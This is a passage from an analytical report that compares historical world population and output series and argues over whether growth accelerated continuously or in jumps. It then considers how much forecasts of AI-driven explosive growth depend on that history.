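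The fitted growth rate for population is close to the actual rate, 1.1 percent, because the fit includes the worldwide fall in fertility, which Roodman thinks explains the late date. Output grew by 2.9 percent in 2019, less than half the rate that the equation implies. If output growth started from 2.9 percent and B stayed at 0.55, output would reach infinity around 2081. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth first returning to the path it has fallen below and then continuing to accelerate.

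### How Roodman allowed for errors in the data

Roodman used the HYDE error bands in two ways. First, he gave uncertain observations less weight, which reduces the influence of a wrong number but does not correct it. If h is the margin of error as a fraction, the weight is 1/(1 + 2h²), so a point from 10,000 BC counts a third as much as a modern one, and the point for AD 1 counts a little under half as much.

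Roodman then shifted the whole series down and up by an amount that depends on the margin of error. The downward shift cuts GWP in AD 1 by about half and barely changes the figures for recent years. It lowers B from 0.55 to 0.49 and moves the median year to 2050. The upward shift roughly doubles GWP in AD 1, raises B to 0.62 and moves the median year to 2043. He concludes that his results are not sensitive to such errors.

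Roodman's results are not sensitive to errors that all point in the same direction. Because the shift changes gradually over time, neighbouring observations move almost together, and much of the growth between them remains. In his main series, GWP rises by 53 percent between AD 1 and AD 1000. After the upward shift it still rises by 14 percent, whereas Biraben's estimates show no population growth over that millennium. Neither shift tests the effect of errors that vary from date to date. A better test would draw a separate error for each date and refit the model, many times over.

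Roodman also fitted the model to De Long's GWP series. When both series end in 2000, switching to De Long's lowers B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moves the median year from 2031 to 2022. But De Long took his population figures from Kremer and derived pre-1820 incomes from Kremer's population growth rates, so the switch changes how income is estimated but keeps the McEvedy and Jones population totals. Roodman did not refit the model with Durand's or Biraben's figures.

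### The industrial revolution and the slowdown since 1960

Roodman's most severe test was to fit the model only to the data before a given date and see where the next observation fell among its predictions. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the predicted range. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though by then the fit included the earlier acceleration. Three such high results in a row would have a probability of one in a thousand if they were independent, and Roodman takes them as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1960 the observations have been low in the predicted range.

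Kremer's results contain a hint of the same break. He found no sign of a change in 1800 when he used all his data, but he did find one when he left out the most recent decades.

The slowdown since 1960 may fit the model even worse than these percentiles suggest, because the model allows for very large shocks. Roodman tied the size of the shocks to the size of the economy to keep the mathematics solvable, and he acknowledges that this may misestimate the randomness. For an economy the size of the world's in 2019, his fitted equation gives yearly growth a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. In his data, world growth since 1950 has stayed between roughly −1 and 7 percent. Because the model assumes such large shocks, decades of growth well below the predicted rate can look like chance.

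## Does the result survive a change of figures, or would a few jumps in growth explain it as well?

All three series show population growth speeding up between 1000 and 1900. Only the McEvedy and Jones series shows a clear acceleration before 1000, so the claim that one law held from the beginnings of farming to the twentieth century depends on whose estimates of ancient population one uses.

### Growth before 1500

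Kremer's simplest evidence that the trend is older than industry is that the average population growth rate in his data roughly doubled, from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 percent a year between AD 1 and 1600.

The table below, calculated for this report, repeats the comparison for all three series using the totals in the U.S. Census Bureau's table. Neither Durand nor Biraben gave a figure for 10,000 BC, so every series starts from McEvedy and Jones's 4 million. Durand gave no figure for 1600, so the second period ends in 1500.

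| Average growth (% a year) | McEvedy and Jones | Biraben | Durand (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 0.061 | 0.039 | 0.033 |

Growth rises by more than 60 percent with McEvedy and Jones's figures, falls slightly with Biraben's, and falls by about a quarter with Durand's.

Most of the difference comes from the total for AD 1. A higher total makes growth look faster before that date and slower after it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, noted in the comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that a 1.5-fold error in the AD 1 population would be enough to change the result. Biraben's total is exactly 1.5 times McEvedy and Jones's.

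The new calculation also depends on its assumptions. If the world had more than about 5 million people in 10,000 BC, Biraben's figures show a slight acceleration instead of a slight slowdown, and the Census Bureau's table gives a range of 1 to 10 million. Ending the second period in 1600, as Kremer did, raises Biraben's second rate to 0.051 percent, 23 percent above his first. The safest conclusion is that the ancient acceleration is small or absent in Biraben's and Durand's figures, whereas Kremer's averages show the growth rate doubling.

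Durand's ranges are too wide to show whether the population grew in the first millennium. If it was at the top of his range in AD 1 and at the bottom in AD 1000, it fell from 330 to 275 million, or by 17 percent. If it was at the bottom in AD 1 and at the top in AD 1000, it rose from 270 to 345 million, or by 28 percent. McEvedy and Jones estimate a rise of 56 percent, twice the largest that Durand's ranges allow.

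Averages over ten thousand years also hide large changes in the growth rate. In the McEvedy and Jones series, population grew by only 0.004 percent a year between 10,000 and 5000 BC, and then by 0.071 percent a year until AD 1, almost the same as Kremer's 0.073 percent for AD 1 to 1600. So even in the series most favourable to Kremer, the acceleration between his two periods comes from including five very slow millennia in the first. Biraben's figures also contain a burst of growth, at 0.18 percent a year between 400 and 200 BC, faster than their average for 1000 to 1500.

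### Growth after 1000

The three series agree much better about the second millennium:

| Average growth (% a year) | McEvedy and Jones | Biraben | Durand (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.094 | 0.119 | 0.092 |
| 1500 to 1750 | 0.211 | 0.206 | 0.181 |
| 1750 to 1900 | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.520 |

Durand's ranges leave little doubt that growth accelerated. Growth could have slowed after 1500 only if the population was near the bottom of his range in 1000, near the top in 1500 and near the bottom again in 1750. Every combination of his figures shows growth accelerating after 1750. The estimators copied from one another, but the later totals also rest on better evidence.

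Growth accelerated, if anything, too steeply for the law that Roodman fitted. In Biraben's figures, the growth rate was 4.2 times as high in 1750–1900 as in 1000–1500, while the typical population was 3.3 times as large. That implies a scale exponent B of about 1.2. The same calculation gives 1.5 for McEvedy and Jones and 1.6 for Durand's midpoints. Roodman's estimate of 0.56 is lower because it covers the whole period since 10,000 BC, including a long earlier stretch in which the growth rate showed little trend.

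### The case for a few jumps

Kremer acknowledged that "a series of particular historical events" might explain his data without any effect of population on technology, but he saw no reason to prefer such an explanation when a simple model already fitted. Garfinkel, who reviewed the evidence in 2020, thinks the alternative is at least as consistent with it as Kremer's model. In this step-change account, the growth rate was low and had no lasting upward trend until the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, when it moved to a higher level.

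He first argues that a regression on the full record cannot distinguish between the two accounts. If population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2 percent a year, the estimate of B would still be significantly above zero. The estimate can even be near 1. Suppose a population averages 100 million people while growing by 0.05 percent a year, and later averages 2 billion while growing by 0.8 percent. Growth has no trend within either period, but the second period has 20 times the population and 16 times the growth rate, so a power law through those two points has a B of 0.93.

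The useful test is therefore whether B is above zero before industrialization. Garfinkel started in 10,000 BC, added one observation at a time and re-estimated B at each step. The estimate did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750, and before then it was significantly below 1. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly positive for most of the period, but this depended largely on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, B was again not significantly positive until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

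In Kremer's weighted regressions, by contrast, population is a significant predictor of growth in every sample that ends after 4000 BC. The results probably differ because his samples begin a million years ago. In his data, growth was below 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC. A single jump in growth when agriculture began would be enough to produce his result.

Garfinkel also fitted whole curves to the data. From 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbolic one with B = 1. When he included the observation for 10,000 BC, both curves fitted about equally badly.

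He has little trust in these results because he considers many of the figures not much better than guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He therefore looked at archaeological work that estimates populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, in a region. Most of the graphs show short, rapid spurts of growth, often when intensive farming began, followed by level or falling populations. In the few thousand years around a spurt, the population often grew as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from AD 1 to 1500.

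That looks more like jumps than a steady acceleration, at least within regions. But the number of surviving remains also depends on how people lived and what they left behind, which is why Christiano distrusts the method for periods when ways of life were changing. Garfinkel read the trends from published graphs and did not run his own statistical analysis. He concludes that we know little about growth rates before modern times.

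### Roodman's replies

Roodman first objected, in the comments below Garfinkel's essay, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above 0, because any B above 0 is enough for a finite-time singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. His essay had used "hyperbolic" sometimes for B = 1 and sometimes for any B above 0, so a reader could mistake evidence that B is not 1 for evidence that B is not above 0.

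The inference from "B is above 0" to a finite-time singularity relies on the growth rate being a power of size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that under other formulas, growth can accelerate without reaching a singularity. If size A grows at the speed f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting size upwards. This integral is finite for f(A) = A^(1+B) with B above 0. For f(A) = A·log(A), the percentage growth rate also rises without limit, but the integral is infinite, so A never reaches infinity. Ord is writing about AI research, but the same mathematics applies to population. Evidence that growth accelerated is therefore not enough to establish a singularity.

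Roodman's second objection is that any curve fits any data if an unexplained error can make up the difference. Comparing two accounts therefore requires saying how the errors should behave, for example that they are independent of one another, and then checking whether they do. Kremer did this, but Roodman complains that advocates of jumps generally have not. He adds that he knows of no simple set of equations that produces growth in jumps, whereas Kremer's theory produces continuous acceleration.

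Kremer's checks leave some doubt, however. The Durbin–Watson statistic is close to 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and lower when they tend to have the same sign. It is 1.10 in his main regression. Kremer suspected a break around 200 BC, and the statistic rises to 1.73 when the regression covers only the period from then to 1960. Neighbouring errors would be expected to share a sign if a single line were the wrong shape for the ancient data.

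Christiano also argues that a model with jumps should be preferred only if it fits much better, because three exponential periods require three growth rates and two jump dates, while the continuous law requires only s and B. He thinks the jumps fit the reliable data badly, since growth kept rising after 1500 instead of jumping once and levelling off. This is a strong objection to a sudden jump around 1760, but a weaker one to a transition that took several centuries, which could produce the same steady rise in the table above.

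Garfinkel and Roodman disagree partly because they have different aims. Garfinkel wants to test Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Every theory allows for faster growth after 1750, so only earlier data can distinguish between them. Roodman wants to extrapolate, so he has no reason to discard the centuries with the best data. When asked what result would favour accelerating growth, Garfinkel suggested a value of B not significantly below 0.5, estimated from accurate data for 5000 BC to 1700 with a realistic model of random shocks. His own regressions used ordinary error terms, and he acknowledged that Roodman's method might give a different answer.

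Roodman and Garfinkel disagree less than they first appear to. Roodman says growth may well have accelerated in episodes, because his own model gave a low probability to output as high as it was in 1820. Garfinkel agrees that a continuous curve is a reasonable tool for extrapolation but gives it little weight. He argues that when a growth rate has recently risen, an accelerating curve will often be the simplest one that fits, but the usual explanation for the rise is a one-off change.

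### Two other readings of similar figures

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, argues the opposite extreme from Garfinkel: that population growth was hyperbolic for 89 percent of the period, that it was never stagnant and that the Industrial Revolution did not change its course. Like Yakovenko, he plots 1 divided by population and looks for straight lines, using mainly the Census Bureau's compilation.

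He finds three of them, with transitions in between. Each line has its own slope, which gives the growth rate per billion people, and its own date of infinity, calculated here from his parameters:

| Period | Growth rate per billion people (% a year) | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 500 BC | 2.21 | 103 BC |
| AD 500 to 1200 | 0.34 | 2013 |
| 1400 to 1950 | 0.45 | 2037 |

The main problem is the first line, which was heading for infinite population in 103 BC. Instead, growth fell from 0.25 percent a year in 500 BC to 0.07 percent in AD 500, although there were more people. Nielsen treats this as a transition from one hyperbola to another. But if the law can break down for a thousand years and resume with a slope less than a sixth as steep, it loses the simplicity that made it attractive. Three hyperbolas with two transitions need at least as many fitted numbers as three exponentials.

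Some of his break may be an artefact of the data. The Census Bureau's table switches from McEvedy and Jones in 500 BC to Biraben in 400 BC, which adds 62 percent to the population in a century. The slowdown is probably real, because neither series on its own shows any growth between AD 200 and 400.

Nielsen later extended the argument to output, using Maddison's figures, in *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained* (2016). He is right that a hyperbola can look like a sudden take-off even when the underlying law hasn't changed. This means a take-off isn't needed to explain the figures, but it doesn't rule one out. The curve he fits to world output also reaches infinity in 1979.

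Yakovenko finds a break around 1700, when a slow curve gave way to a hyperbola, but Nielsen denies that this break exists. If the slow curve had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people. If the roughly exponential growth that Yakovenko finds from 10,000 to 3000 BC had continued, it would have only 0.2 billion.

His break is probably too sharp. At 1693, where his two curves meet, the growth rate jumps from 0.09 to 0.39 percent a year. In Biraben's figures, growth was already 0.23 percent in the sixteenth century, slowed to 0.16 percent in the seventeenth, and then rose to 0.25 percent in 1700–1750 and 0.43 percent in 1750–1800. The change took generations, and the slow curve was failing well before 1693. (Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, but does so by assuming that history contained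 six "hard steps", so his date is not much of a check on the population figures.)

### How much do forecasts of explosive growth depend on this?

Some AI forecasters use this history to argue that very fast growth would have a precedent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. He gives three reasons to think it could, and only one relies on a theory of the distant past, Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas. Falling birth rates broke the loop around 1880, and AI systems that could replace workers would restore it, because an economy can use extra output to build more of them.

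Davidson's second reason comes from models of modern growth, many of which predict explosive growth if machines can substitute well enough for labour. The third is that growth has risen greatly before and nobody understands the causes well enough to rule out another rise. Neither reason requires past growth to have followed a smooth curve. He accepts that a step-change account would make explosive growth by 2100 less likely, but says that ruling out such growth would require an explanation of why the jumps have stopped. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions persuades him that the loop was important, but Roodman's trouble with the nineteenth century persuades him that something else changed as well.

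Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, considers the same possibility in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He writes that if better data undermined the accelerating curve, he would need to replace Roodman's projection, but his other conclusions "would still look about right", with somewhat weaker arguments behind them. As a replacement, he offers a 2000 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who treated history as a sequence of exponential periods. Hanson concluded that if the next jump resembled earlier ones, the economy's doubling time might fall to two weeks or less.

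Giving up the continuous law therefore doesn't necessarily make the forecast less dramatic, but it leaves very little to base the forecast on. There have been only two jumps since humans lived by foraging, and Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to expect the next one to follow their pattern. Garfinkel concludes from the same two jumps only that at least one more is more likely than not, without saying when it would come or how large it would be. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu also cites the farming and industrial revolutions as precedents, and his argument works equally well if growth came in jumps.

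Much of the work from 2026 doesn't rely on the ancient record. Ord mentions Kremer as an example of hyperbolic growth but bases his case on equations for AI research. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fit their model to the past few decades of automation and get either explosive or ordinary growth, depending on their assumptions. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue from what drives economic growth today. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable expectation.

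Asterisk's article also reports that arguments of any kind have done little to change people's minds. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records in earlier tournaments gave a median 5 percent chance that world growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median among AI experts was 25 percent. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed the same. The article attributes this to weak arguments and different starting beliefs.

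Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, still uses history but needs no ancient population figures. British income per head grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 and by 1.02 percent a year between 1850 and 1913, some 15 times as fast. People often cite this as a precedent for a tenfold acceleration now. Clancy objects that income varied so much from year to year before industrialization that single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common, while such years are much rarer today. Relative to normal yearly variation, an equally large acceleration today would raise growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8 percent a year. This is a good reason not to treat a tenfold acceleration as an equally large change in both periods. But good and bad harvests largely cancel out over a century, so yearly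 variation may be the wrong measure for judging a change in the long-run average.
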